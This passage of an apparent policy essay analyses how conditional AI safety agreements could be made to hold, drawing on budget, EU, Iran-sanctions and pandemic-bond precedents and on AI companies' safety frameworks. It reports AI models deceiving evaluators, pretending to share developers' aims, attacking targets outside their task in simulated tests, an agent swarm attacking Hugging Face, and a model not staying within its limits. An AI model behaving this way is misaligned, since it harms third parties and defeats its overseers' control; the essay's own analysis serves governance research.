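Payment could discourage voluntary contributions in AI. The companies in the White House accord promised to hire auditors without being paid. If governments started paying for audits, the next company might wait for an offer. Payment should therefore go only to contributions that a party would refuse to make for free, and a negotiator can't identify these without knowing what the party really believes about the risk.

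### Feigned optimism

A party that actually puts the danger at 15% would gain 5 units from the unconditional promise, so it would sign without payment. If it claims to believe 2%, it can collect at least 8.05 units on top of that gain. Paying only if the world turns out to be safe does little to deter this false claim, because the party still sees an 85% chance of collecting.

The pessimist could try to expose the pretence by requiring the optimist to pay a fine if a warning appears. But with the poor test, a sincere optimist expects a warning 5.5% of the time and the pretender 8.8%, so only a large fine would separate them. To make pretending unprofitable and still leave the sincere optimist willing to sign, the fine would have to be about 250 units, two and a half times the loss from a catastrophe.

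What a party does is better evidence of how much risk it sees than what it says. A government that hardens its own data centres against rogue models, or a company that buys insurance against them, probably takes the danger more seriously than it admits. A party also gains less from understating the risk when it is threatened than when it is paid. Even a deceived pessimist keeps about 22 units after paying 8.05, compared with 10.5 from the conditional promise. The long-term harm may be greater, because a government that earns money from a low estimate has little reason to fund research that might raise it.

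### The politics of paying a rival

Voters may resent payments to a competitor even when both countries benefit. Sælen cites political scientist David Victor's warning that Western nations will be wary of paying to clean up the energy systems of economic competitors such as China and Brazil. AI chips also raise military fears. Esposito and Sergi report that a House committee advanced a bill in January 2026 that would give Congress 30 days to block each licence to export advanced chips to a foreign adversary. GZERO Media expects Congress to add further controls to the annual defence bill (*The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*).

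Some experts also doubt that a payment would work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says China has little willingness to make and keep robust AI safety commitments, and favours pressure. This low willingness is a good reason to pay in instalments after inspection, but it doesn't show that China would refuse a well-designed offer.

The United States and China already exchange benefits when both can present the result as a trade deal. Under their truce, Beijing guarantees supplies of rare earths and Washington lowers tariffs, according to NDTV. In November, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped fulfil a pledge from the May summit, The Straits Times reports. A similar deal could include a safety measure in exchange for tariff cuts or aircraft orders, but disputes over tariffs or aircraft could then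 disrupt the safety measure.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down without paying China to agree. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This weakens the case for a large payment if Washington's main worry is losing its lead. A pessimist who thinks a Chinese model could itself cause a catastrophe would still need China to take the safety measure.

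## Making an obligation hold once its trigger fires

A payment can persuade an optimist to sign, but the pessimist benefits only if the optimist later does what it promised. If the optimist still sees no danger when the trigger fires, the same belief that made it more willing to sign gives it a reason to break the promise.

### The penalty needed

Suppose a party thinks danger from AI is impossible and is considering signing the conditional promise from the numerical example, where the safety measure costs 10 units and the test gives a false alarm in 5% of safe worlds. It expects the trigger to fire 5% of the time, so its expected cost of signing is 0.5 units. A small diplomatic gain, such as a state visit or a minor trade concession, could be worth more than that.

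If the test then gives a warning, this party assumes that it is a false alarm. It now faces a certain cost of 10 for a measure that it thinks will achieve nothing. If it is to sign in good faith and then comply, two conditions must hold:

To sign: gain from signing ≥ 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

To comply: penalty for refusing ≥ 10

The penalty has to be twenty times the gain that persuaded the party to sign. A more reliable test raises this ratio. If the test gave a false alarm in only 1% of safe worlds, a gain of 0.1 units would be enough for the party to sign, but the penalty would still have to be 10 units, a hundred times as much.

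With a smaller penalty, the party can sign without intending to comply. If the penalty is 2 units, it expects to lose only 0.1 by signing. The pessimist may then be worse off than with no agreement, because it could take the measure after a warning, give up 10 units, and find out too late that the other party had done nothing.

The table compares this party with a sceptic who puts the danger at 0.12% and with the optimist at 2%.

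| Estimate of danger when signing | 0% | 0.12% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from signing and complying | −0.5 | −0.41 | +0.95 |
| Estimate after a warning | 0% | 1.9% | 25% |
| Gain from complying after a warning | −10 | −8.1 | +14.6 |
| Penalty needed | 10 | 8.1 | None |

The warning persuades the optimist at 2%, so it complies without any penalty. But the measure may cost more by then, because a capability trigger is likely to fire just as AI becomes more valuable. If the cost had risen to 30 units, even this optimist would refuse unless it faced a penalty of at least 5.4.

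A party that sees no danger has little reason to fear that the pessimist will stop complying too, unless it wants to slow down a rival. The penalty has to take away something it values, such as money, trade or access to chips.

### The American budget cuts of 2013

In 2011 Democrats and Republicans in the US Congress disagreed about how to reduce the budget deficit. The Budget Control Act told a joint committee to find $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If it failed, automatic cuts would hit both defence and civilian programmes, as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Sequestration by the Numbers* explains. The cuts were meant to be unpleasant enough to force a deal and, according to Infoplease's *The 2013 Sequester*, "were never intended to go into effect".

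The committee failed, and Congress missed its deadline of 15 January 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budget “Sequestration” and Selected Program Exemptions and Special Rules*. The first cuts were due on 2 January 2013. Congress postponed them to 1 March and cancelled two months' worth, but President Obama signed the order for the remaining $85 billion that day. A second law raised the spending limits for 2014 and 2015.

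Nobody disputed that the trigger had fired, and the cuts began because stopping them required a new law. But Congress had imposed the duty on itself, so it could also change that duty. Each time, it had to replace the cuts with something else. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011* notes that both laws that eased the cuts contained provisions to offset the relief.

A similar clause might hold better in an AI agreement. Both American parties had programmes they wanted to protect, so both had a reason to ease the cuts. A pessimist wants the safety measure to continue, so an optimist that needed the pessimist's consent to relax it would have to offer a lot in return.

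### The European deficit rules

When a government's deficit exceeds 3% of GDP, European Union rules start a disciplinary procedure that moves in stages and can end in sanctions. *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* dates the European Commission's opening reports to November 2002 for Germany and April 2003 for France. The finance ministers agreed that both deficits were excessive and set deadlines for correcting them.

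After the deadlines passed, the Commission asked the ministers to find that neither country had done enough and to give both formal notice to act. It wanted each to cut its deficit by at least 0.8% of GDP in 2004, according to Mondaq's *ECJ Overturns Council Suspension of Deficit Proceedings Against Germany and France*. The ministers voted on 25 November 2003, and the proposal fell short of the required majority. They instead suspended both procedures and relied on the governments' own promises. The European Central Bank warned of "serious dangers" that day in its *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions*.

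The Commission sued and won only half of its case. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled the suspension because the ministers had departed from their own rules. But it held that failing to reach a majority was not a decision, so nobody could challenge it. The ministers could therefore halt a procedure by not voting for the next step. A German finance ministry spokesman concluded that "there is no automatism in the deficit procedures", Deutsche Welle's *Germany Welcomes Court Ruling* (2004) reported.

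The EU's 3% deficit limit was clear, and France and Germany had exceeded it. But exceeding it led only to a series of votes among governments that might one day want the same leniency. An AI treaty would have this weakness if inspectors reported a dangerous test result to a council of member states, which then had to vote for a halt. States that doubted the danger could prevent the halt by abstaining.

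### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed this weakness by requiring a vote to keep sanctions lifted, instead of a vote to reimpose them. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. The governments most worried about Iran feared that if it broke the deal, they would not have the votes to impose sanctions again. Under the procedure described in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015), any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, so a single permanent member could make the sanctions return, and no other member could veto that.

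France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice in August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief got four of the nine votes it needed, according to Mishra (2025). *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions* (Massoud, 2025) reports that a proposal backed by Russia and China to delay the sanctions for six months also got four votes a week later. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

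Russia and China deny that this happened. They say that the three European governments had no right to use the mechanism and that the sanctions ended for good when the 2015 resolution expired on 18 October 2025. They have also kept the Council from enforcing the sanctions. The UN committee that oversees the sanctions still had no chair in September 2026 and could do no work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). That month Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the panel of experts that would have tracked violations, although 11 of the 15 Council members voted for it.

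The sanctions returned without a vote, but the committee's chair and the expert panel still needed the Council's approval. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office maintains in *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate* that the sanctions bind every UN member, but accepts that the panel will no longer operate. The United States now wants an independent group of countries to monitor compliance, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid part of this problem by appointing and funding inspectors before any trigger fires, but they could not make a great power carry out a duty that it says doesn't exist.

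### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to raise money for poor countries in an epidemic. Investors handed over the money at the start and would lose part of it if an outbreak met a set formula. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists conditions that include:

- at least 250 deaths in eligible countries
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
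- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- exponential growth of cases in eligible countries

An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, applied the formula, and its findings bound both the World Bank and the investors. On 9 April 2020 it found that cases in the eligible countries were not yet growing exponentially, although Covid-19 had killed more than 100,000 people worldwide, as Gulf Times reported. A week later, with newer data, it found exponential growth. The World Bank then paid out $195.84 million, the most that the terms allowed for a coronavirus. The bondholders lost $132.5 million, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020), and related insurance contracts covered the rest.

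The investors could not renege, because the World Bank already had their money, but the payment came late. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* attributes the delay to the complex formula and says the virus was by then well advanced in many of the countries the bonds were meant to help. The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the trigger fired. This figure is weak reassurance, since countries that test few people report few cases. The World Bank did not renew the scheme after the bonds matured that July.

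The waiting period and the growth condition protected investors from paying for an outbreak that soon died out. Investors who cannot escape a payment later have good reason to demand such protection before they buy. An optimist would do the same in an AI agreement. The more firmly the agreement binds the optimist, the harder it will bargain for a strict trigger, which is more likely to fire too late or not at all.

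### Disputes over whether the trigger fired

A party that wants to escape its obligation is more likely to claim that the trigger hasn't fired than to admit that it is breaking its word. This is probably the most common form of reneging. Russia and China, for example, said that there were no valid UN sanctions. The European ministers likewise declined to find that France and Germany had done too little.

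Denial is attractive because it makes punishment less likely. Other states may be unsure who is right, or may use the doubt as an excuse to do nothing. If denial lets a party escape the penalty half the time, the penalty in the example has to be 20 units instead of 10.

Galbraith divides a trigger like the one in the Iran resolution into three parts: who may activate it, what standard they must apply, and how long it takes to have effect. States have disputed who may activate it since at least 2020. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), the United States claimed that it could still activate the trigger despite having left the deal in 2018. In March 2026 Russia argued that France, Germany and the United Kingdom had lost the right through their own violations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.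 According to a letter in the records of the United Nations (2025), the parties had to exhaust the deal's procedure for settling disputes before activating the trigger.

The standard left less to argue about, because it required only that the complaining state *believe* Iran was failing to perform. An AI agreement can't copy this, because the pessimist could then activate the trigger at will. Galbraith thinks the Security Council should usually set a stricter standard in future.

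A party will find it harder to deny that the trigger has fired if the trigger is a named test result rather than the danger itself. A party that thinks the danger is impossible can then call the result a false alarm but must still meet the obligation. As with the pandemic bonds, the parties can agree in advance that an outside body's reading of the result is final.

They can also agree to comply while they argue. If the optimist loses half a unit a year by following the safety measure, it loses a quarter of a unit during a six-month dispute. If compliance waits until the dispute ends, the pessimist could lose all of its protection. The parties would need a deadline for the ruling, or the pessimist could keep a restriction in force by prolonging the argument.

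### Automatic effect and reversed votes

The European case suggests that an obligation should start without a vote, and the American and Iranian cases show that this is possible. An AI agreement could state that a halt begins a week after a model passes the named test, unless both parties vote to cancel it. An optimist that wanted to avoid the halt would then have to get the pessimist's consent or openly break the agreement.

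A reversed vote also makes false alarms more damaging. After a warning in the numerical example, the pessimist puts the danger at 91% and is unlikely to agree to cancel the halt, even if the optimist has good evidence of a mistake. The optimist would want protection against this before signing, so the agreement could require a second, independent test within a few months and end the halt if that test gave no warning.

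The parties can give the duty more force by writing it into domestic law before the treaty takes effect. A company that kept training a model after the trigger fired would then be breaking the law, and its government would not need a new decision to stop it. This constrains companies more than governments, which can change the law. Congress eased its own cuts, and a government with fewer checks on its power could probably change such a law more quickly. Each party would have to judge how firmly the law binds the other's leaders.

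Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a stronger kind of automatic effect in *Part III* of a study of controls built into AI chips. Their proposed chips would carry a small tamper-resistant processor that enforced agreed rules, such as a ban on training a model above a compute threshold unless it had passed certain safety checks. All the major states would have to sign any change to the rules, so no government could suddenly free its own chips. Each version of the rules would expire after, say, three months, and the chips would then lock down. A majority of those states could extend the existing rules, so one state could not shut down everyone's computing by withholding its signature.

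A state could still leave gradually by making chips without the processor, but the others would have time to react. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the rules would be hard to write, because a chip often can't detect whether a computation is dangerous. They also describe a worse failure, in which one state secretly finds a way around the controls and then blocks any repair, while its rivals' chips remain restricted. Partly for this reason, they think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable. If one side discovered the other cheating, it could respond at once.

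Their estimate of stability also depends on the parties' beliefs about the risk. It suggests that two rivals could both prefer to keep an agreement if each saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from an unrestrained race. The optimist, who puts the chance at 2%, would reach that level only after a warning. The party that thinks danger impossible would never reach it, so it would have a motive to look for a way around the chips.

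### Deposits and other stakes

A deposit is the most direct way to provide the missing penalty. Each party gives 10 units to a third party when it signs and loses them if it refuses to act after the trigger fires. The party that thinks danger is impossible then has no reason to renege, because refusing costs as much as complying.

A deposit also helps reveal who intends to comply. Suppose the pessimist requires a deposit of 10 units and offers no payment for signing. The optimist at 2% still signs, because it expects to comply and gain 0.95. The sceptic at 0.12% and the party that thinks danger impossible both expect to lose, so they refuse. If the pessimist needs one of them to sign, it can add a payment of a little over 0.5 units and rely on the deposit to secure compliance.

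The forfeited money should not go to the pessimist, because the pessimist would then profit from every finding that the other party had reneged. It could pay for safety research or go to countries outside the agreement. Washington and Beijing would also have to find a holder that neither could pressure, and few institutions would satisfy both governments.

The size of the deposit is a more serious limit. The deposit has to match the cost of the duty when the trigger fires. That cost may be far higher than when the parties sign. Investors could put up $320 million for pandemic bonds, but no government is likely to deposit the full value of its lead in AI. Deposits are therefore more practical for companies, or for small duties such as admitting inspectors.

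A party can also stand to lose payments it has yet to receive. If the pessimist owes it 12 units over the next six years, it stands to lose 12 units by reneging now. That amount shrinks with each instalment, to only 4 units after four years, so the pessimist should hold back a large final payment.

### Making compliance cheaper

The parties can also reduce the penalty they need by doing some of the work before the trigger fires. A company might build secure data centres or plan how to keep serving customers during a halt. Suppose this preparation costs 1 unit and lowers the later cost of the measure from 10 units to 5. The penalty needed then also falls from 10 units to 5. The party that thinks danger impossible now expects to lose 1.25 units by signing (1 + 0.05 × 5), which is more than it would lose without the preparation, but the penalty is only four times that amount.

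By preparing in advance, a party bears part of the cost while it still wants the benefits of signing. Inspectors can also check the preparations before any warning appears. If a government hasn't prepared a year after signing, the pessimist learns early that it may not comply and can stop paying. The pandemic bonds didn't fund advance preparation, since their money could go only to countries that an outbreak had already reached.

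Dividing the measure into small steps also reduces the penalty needed. Suppose there are five steps of 2 units each, and each new step requires a new warning. A party that thinks danger is impossible expects only a 5% chance of another false alarm. Refusing a step saves it the 2 units due now and, on average, about 0.1 units for later steps, so a deposit of about 2.1 units is enough to make it comply.

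This works only if every step depends on fresh evidence. If the first warning started all five steps on a fixed schedule, refusing the first would save the whole 10 units, and a small deposit would no longer be enough. A misleading test might also repeat the same false alarm, so the party would expect more steps and need a larger penalty to comply. Some measures also can't be divided the way a cut in computing can. For example, a government can't secure only part of a stolen model.

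## What AI companies did when their own triggers fired

Leading AI companies have published safety policies built on if-then obligations since 2023. Some of the triggers have fired, which makes these policies the only if-then obligations in AI with a track record. But each company writes its own policy, tests its own models, decides whether a trigger has fired, and can change the text without anyone else's consent.

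### What the companies promised

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and elsewhere agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to the UK government, in extreme cases they would "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that other organisations joined later.

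Companies with opposite views of the danger could sign this text because each set its own thresholds. A company that saw little risk could choose a threshold it never expected to reach. Some signatories seem not to have published any thresholds. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count only 12 companies with such a framework by early 2026, which would mean at least four of the original 16 had missed the deadline by a year.

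Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under the version in force in early 2025, a higher level applied once a model reached a listed capability, or if Anthropic had not established that the model was well below it. If Anthropic couldn't put that level's safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and release.

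OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each type of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

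Google DeepMind promised less in its first framework, from May 2024. It listed dangerous capabilities, such as enabling an amateur to carry out severe cyberattacks, but committed only to draw up a plan once tests gave an early warning. In 2025 Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report for its flagship model, and the first version had few details, according to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025). Until such a report appears, outsiders can't tell whether a trigger has fired.

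### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's trigger threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It had not determined whether the model had crossed it. Anthropic's chief scientist told TIME that the model was better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons.

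Anthropic's substantial safeguards included separate AI programs, called Constitutional Classifiers, that monitor what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of information about weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who could get around the classifiers. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out under these limits, which gives Anthropic a chance to notice.

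Anthropic's adoption of the ASL-3 standard is the clearest case of compliance so far. The company acted on ambiguous evidence, as a pessimist would want, and Anthropic (2026) later credited the policy with pushing it to build stronger safeguards. But Anthropic says it could meet the standard at reasonable cost, and it could still sell the model.

The numerical example suggests why cost matters when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose that 95% of dangerous models pass a quick biology test, but so do 70% of harmless ones. A pass raises the optimist's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous only from 2% to 2.7%, well below the 10% at which the safety measure is worth taking. If the measure cost 1 unit instead of 10, that threshold would fall to 1%, and even the optimist would take the measure.

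### Edits shortly before the text mattered

Anthropic also changed several promises shortly before they would have become demanding. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of revisions, and a separate history on the company's website gives more detail.

| Date of change | What Anthropic changed | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below | 52 days before it applied ASL-3 |
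| 14 May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | 8 days before it applied ASL-3 |
| 24 February 2026 | Replaced a threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work with a higher one | 14 days after it said the old threshold was getting hard to rule out |

Anthropic gave reasons for the first two changes. It said that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, so defining each level in advance added needless complexity. It said it narrowed the security standard because someone trying to make a weapon was more likely to trick the model into helping than to steal it, and few employees would be able to steal it.

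Critics were not satisfied. Lovely recalls that in 2023 Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic later added that its current policy defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4, but Lovely replied that the detailed warning tests it had also promised were missing. Critics of the security change suspected that Anthropic could not meet the older standard. They also pointed out that hackers often take over an employee's account, so a company that isn't secure against its own staff may not be secure against outsiders.

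In the third change, Anthropic removed a duty as well as a threshold. Under the old policy, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said that ruling it out required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with one that applies when a model can compress two years of AI progress into one year, and dropped the promise of an affirmative case.

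Anthropic may have rewritten its policy to correct mistakes rather than to avoid being bound by it. Any company is likely to examine a rule most closely, and so find its mistakes, when it is about to apply it. But the other party to an agreement would have trouble telling which motive was behind a change. Drafters could reduce suspicion by making any amendment take effect only after a delay of, say, six months, and by keeping the old terms for models already in training.

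### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, also removed the pledge to pause, before the company had needed to pause under it. Karnofsky, an originator of if-then commitments, led the work on the new version.

Anthropic's main reason is that one company can't keep the world safe by pausing on its own. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also found that a company might not be able to build some of the strongest safeguards by itself. It cites a RAND report that found security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security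 agencies.

In the numerical example, even the pessimist would refuse to take the safety measure alone, which supports the first argument. The argument is weaker for safeguards on a company's own models, because these prevent some harm whatever rivals do. Anthropic, for example, kept its ASL-3 protections.

The old pledge had never been completely firm. A footnote in the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The 2024 version's condition was much easier to meet. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

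OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only if it confirms that the risks have changed, announces the adjustment publicly, judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. If every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lead all the others to lower their standards, although under OpenAI's terms each would have to stay slightly above it.

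Version 3.0 replaces the pledge with promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and no rival is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the rivals with such models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it has matched them. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, which is the case that worries pessimists most.

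Williams and Freund were at first critical of the change. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and breaking the pledge would have attracted public scrutiny. They don't expect a published report of unacceptable risk to have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway. They also worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding anything in return. (Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it grades itself on.)

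On balance, though, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep. Anthropic could have used the old policy's escape clause, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. They also report Anthropic's argument that when a trigger has burdensome consequences for a company, the company has a reason not to declare that the trigger has fired.

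### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed sentence

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity led to a dispute over wording. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). But in the document published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence the model reached the threshold and was activating the safeguards anyway.

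OpenAI aimed its safeguards mostly at criminals. As its *Cyber Safety* explains, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, which prohibits companies from making misleading statements about their compliance. The group said the framework also required safeguards against *misalignment*, meaning the model itself deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have used them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the extra safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series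 of actions without human direction.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The framework's list of safeguards for High cyber models includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear in a neighbouring column that describes the risks. But OpenAI's reading has some basis, because that column mentions misbehaviour by the model only in combination with autonomy, and this combination is presumably the reason for the safeguard. The requirement also applies to use inside OpenAI, which outsiders can't easily observe.

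OpenAI published its interpretation of the duty in the safety report it released with the model. The first public clarification therefore came from the company bound by the duty, on the day it had to comply. Under OpenAI's interpretation, the duty depends on a capability for which the framework had not yet set any milestones.

OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework covers the requirements of California and the European Union, while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a similar compliance document. Separating legal duties from voluntary promises may make it harder for a regulator to hold either company to the more ambitious promises.

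### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's Critical threshold has activated the heaviest duty of any company trigger so far. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached that threshold in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). By then it was also dealing with the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of its own agents. It halted some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026).

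On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model, and it began releasing the model two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

OpenAI stopped some work before it had proof of danger, and it gave up some of the model's value at release. It is harder to judge whether it fully complied with its April 2025 framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and its own leaders have approved them. The company can therefore end the halt by writing a standard and deciding that it has met it. The standard may be a good one, but a rival government would have to take OpenAI's word for that. Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules because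 of the attack.

Restricting who can use a model does little about what the model might do by itself. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Because these were simulations without the normal protections, they don't show how often the released model would do this.

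OpenAI went further with the next version. It shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the strongest evidence that a company will give up revenue over a safety result. It is weaker evidence for if-then obligations, because OpenAI may have judged only that customers wouldn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a company that thinks AI risk is low could have made the same decision for that reason.

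### Warning signs that came without a response

Some critics argue that companies have already passed the point at which they would once have agreed to stop. They propose *retroactive if-then commitments*, under which a company would work out what warning signs a reasonable person would have written down in, say, 2020, and act as if it had promised then to respond to them. Their list includes a model that appears to deceive people or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this in tests, so these critics think companies should pause until safety researchers agree on what precautions the behaviour calls for.

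An outside evaluator's warning about Claude Opus 4 did not trigger any of Anthropic's thresholds, because at the time they concerned weapons and the automation of research, not deception. A reader commenting on Lovely's article quotes the evaluator, Apollo Research, which found that an early version of the model deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing that version. The reader complains that Anthropic did not hire Apollo again to test the final version.

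Defenders of the companies reply that many early thresholds were poor choices. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 it reduced this to a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing, because it had concluded that the level of capability it first considered did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. Defenders also argue that a pause in 2023 would have prevented almost no risk and would have kept researchers from studying more capable models.

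Both arguments can be right about different warnings. Suppose that in 2020 the parties had thought a deceptive model would be as informative as a warning from the original test in the numerical example. Seeing one should then have raised the optimist's estimate from 2% to 25%. If the optimist now says that such models are equally common in both kinds of world, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the estimate stays at 2%. The optimist may have learned something about how language models work, or may be making an excuse after the event.

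People can't use a retroactive commitment to distinguish between the two, because nobody wrote down the error rates. They can also choose the imagined promise with hindsight, picking the signs that have since appeared and forgetting those that haven't. Drafters should therefore record, at signing, how often each party expects the trigger to fire if AI is safe. A party that later calls the trigger a false alarm would then have to explain what it has learned since.

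### How far the record applies to agreements

We can learn more from the companies' experience about measuring danger than about keeping promises to others. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would convince other companies and governments to act, but it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study is finished.

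This problem would be at least as serious in a treaty. Anthropic could settle its own doubts by choosing caution, but two governments with opposite views would each have a reason to settle such doubts differently. Anthropic's experience suggests that real tests may not raise an optimistic party's estimate of the risk enough to make it comply without a penalty.

The repeals are less informative. Anthropic withdrew its pledge largely because its rivals had promised nothing in return, and a binding agreement would remove that reason. It had no treaty partner, and it was not an optimist that had stopped believing in the danger. The record therefore can't show whether an optimist would keep a burdensome promise when the other side was keeping one too.

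The easiest duties to keep seem to be those that let companies go on selling their models. Companies filtered requests, improved security and restricted access. The pauses in training that OpenAI announced in August lasted only weeks, and no company has yet stopped for a year because its own policy required it to.

Under its new promises, Anthropic will match its rivals' precautions only if it has "strong evidence" that all of them can contain the risk, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know. Inspectors with access to every company could provide that evidence, but no company can give inspectors access to its rivals.

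## Treaties signed while the threat was disputed

The AI companies could rewrite their safety policies because they had made no promises to a partner who could object. In a treaty, states make promises to each other, and they have signed several while still arguing about the threat, including treaties on acid rain, the ozone layer, weather weapons and Arctic fishing.

### Acid rain: a convention without limits

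In the 1970s fish were disappearing from lakes in southern Norway and Sweden. Scandinavian scientists blamed acid rain, which forms when sulphur dioxide from burning coal and oil mixes with water in the air. They argued that much of the sulphur came from Britain and central Europe. In 1977 a study by the OECD, an organisation of industrial countries, confirmed that sulphur travels that far. Britain and West Germany, two of the largest emitters, still doubted that their sulphur was doing the damage or that expensive filters on power stations would stop it.

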